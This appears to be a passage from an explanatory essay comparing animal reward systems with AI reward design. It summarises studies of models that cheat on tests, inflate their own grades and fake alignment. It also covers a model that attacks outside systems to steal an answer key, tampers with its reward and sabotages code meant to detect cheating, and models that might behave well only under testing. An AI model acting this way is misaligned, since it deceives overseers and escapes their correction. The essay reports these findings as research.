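METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If nobody had checked, cheating would have made the model look more than 20 times as capable, so it did not harm the model as a craving can harm an animal.

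In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although the training had not rewarded any of this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they alone did not determine how the model behaved.

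In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments they knew could be cheated. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems outside its task to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The starting model never made such attacks. But the trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

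The 2025 model did attempt sabotage, so the two studies had different results on how far the damage spreads. Their models and training methods differed, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. In the 2026 study, the researchers also deliberately chose vulnerable environments, so the result is a warning about training in which developers do little to prevent cheating, rather than a measurement of ordinary training.

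Models that cheat may be pursuing reward, or they may only have picked up habits that used to earn it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders rewarded one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If, for example, the first copy used the style its graders reward in 70 per cent of its answers and the second copy used that same style in 30 per cent, the gap of 40 percentage points would measure how strongly the model follows what it believes about graders.

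Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The gap grew during training, while the model's tendency to side with other authorities changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended more on whether it believed that graders reward honesty. As a check, they tested an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

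A person who behaved like this would care about the pleasure signal itself, not just about food and friends. The extreme case is wireheading. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested for it by letting language models grade their own work. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did simple arithmetic, classified film reviews and summarised news articles. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.

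In theory, a model that learns to maximise its own grade should always award itself full marks. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 on average and full marks earn 1. Inflating a grade then gains the model at least 0.8 on average, and it loses no later reward because it can inflate the next grade too.

The experiment largely confirmed this. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Not all of the grade inflation was wireheading, since models rated their summaries about 0.55 too high even when their grades had no effect on the reward. On arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, so wireheading does not always prevent useful work. Africa and Ting caution that larger models may behave differently.

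A language model that gives its own summaries the top score doesn't lose anything it needs to run, unlike Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats, because its electricity supply doesn't depend on how good the summaries are.

### Rewards with a set point

Some researchers want to build something like satiety into AI systems by giving them goals with limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to such goals. In the simplest test, a model had to hold a number near a target. At each step the model chose how much to add, and a random change then raised or lowered the number. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. Whenever the number was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

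Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly kept a single number near its target. But when Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave them two independent numbers to control, both models sometimes let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then began adding to the second number at almost every step. After 100 steps, that number was 227 above its target of 100. The last addition earned the model 3 points, while the penalty at that step was 2,270. In another run, the excess reached almost 11,000. The models could not lower a number directly, but they could have added nothing and waited for random changes to lower it, as they did when there was only one.

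The model would have earned more reward by behaving well, so the reward function was not at fault. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copied their own recent actions. They ran each test only ten times per model, and both models are now old. The models also received their rewards as text and were not trained on them, so the experiment cannot show how a model trained on rewards with set points would behave.

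Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards that level off or fall as each goal is met. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units of effort between two goals. If the reward is the total effort, putting all 10 units into one goal is as good as putting 5 into each. If the reward for each goal is ln(1 + effort), an even split gives a total reward of 3.6, compared with 2.4 for putting everything into one goal, so the agent has a reason not to neglect either.

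A set point does not remove every reason for extreme behaviour. Suppose an agent's only reward is for keeping a room at 20°C, and it is 99 per cent sure of succeeding. It can still slightly increase its expected reward by locking everyone out so that nobody opens a window. Limiting the reward makes this gain small, but a small gain is enough if the reward includes no penalty for locking people out. Designers can also choose the wrong set point, and the agent will try just as hard to maintain it.

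Developers might instead let an automatic search find a good reward function, as evolution did. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed AI agents that learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, while the user's feedback adjusts which results count. Steven Byrnes objected that such a search fails if every reward function available to it is bad. For example, if every candidate rewards good results on a patient's medical tests, and none can detect whether the results are genuine, they will all reward an agent that falsifies results well enough. More feedback would help only if it let the search reach reward functions outside that set.

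Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would give a highly capable agent good motives. Some of the proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues tested were harmless, which shows that an imperfect reward can be good enough for a limited agent with a narrow task. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because those agents could not deceive the people who judged them.

### What removes a bad reward

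Natural selection has acted against faulty reward systems for millions of years. Animals that strongly preferred poison to food, for example, left few descendants. By contrast, a faulty reward for an AI system stays in place unless developers notice it and decide to correct it.

Unlike natural selection, developers can test a reward in simulation, change it overnight and go back to an earlier version of the model. But they can correct only the problems they detect. Suppose 20 of 100 trained models have learned harmful behaviour. If tests catch 18 of them, two of the 82 models that pass are harmful. If the harmful models learn to behave well during tests, and the tests catch only 10, then 10 of the 90 models that pass are harmful. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected this. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry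 more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

Training can also strengthen a fault that selection would weaken. An AI system that fools its grader gets a higher reward, so further training makes the same behaviour more likely. But an animal keeps learning from its reward system throughout its life, while developers usually stop training a language model before they release it. After that, a bad reward no longer makes the model's behaviour worse, though the model also can't learn from the consequences of what it does.

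The biggest difference is that a faulty evolved reward system harms the animal that has it, while a misspecified reward in an AI system can harm other people. A mouse without dopamine starves, and a child who feels no pain bites through their own tongue. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the programs that stranded their passengers scored higher than the ones that let them join the road. An AI system with a harmful aim may be useful enough to its owners that they run more copies of it, even as it harms others. Even if such a system depended on people for electricity and repairs, and eventually failed because it had harmed them, its failure would come too late to protect them.
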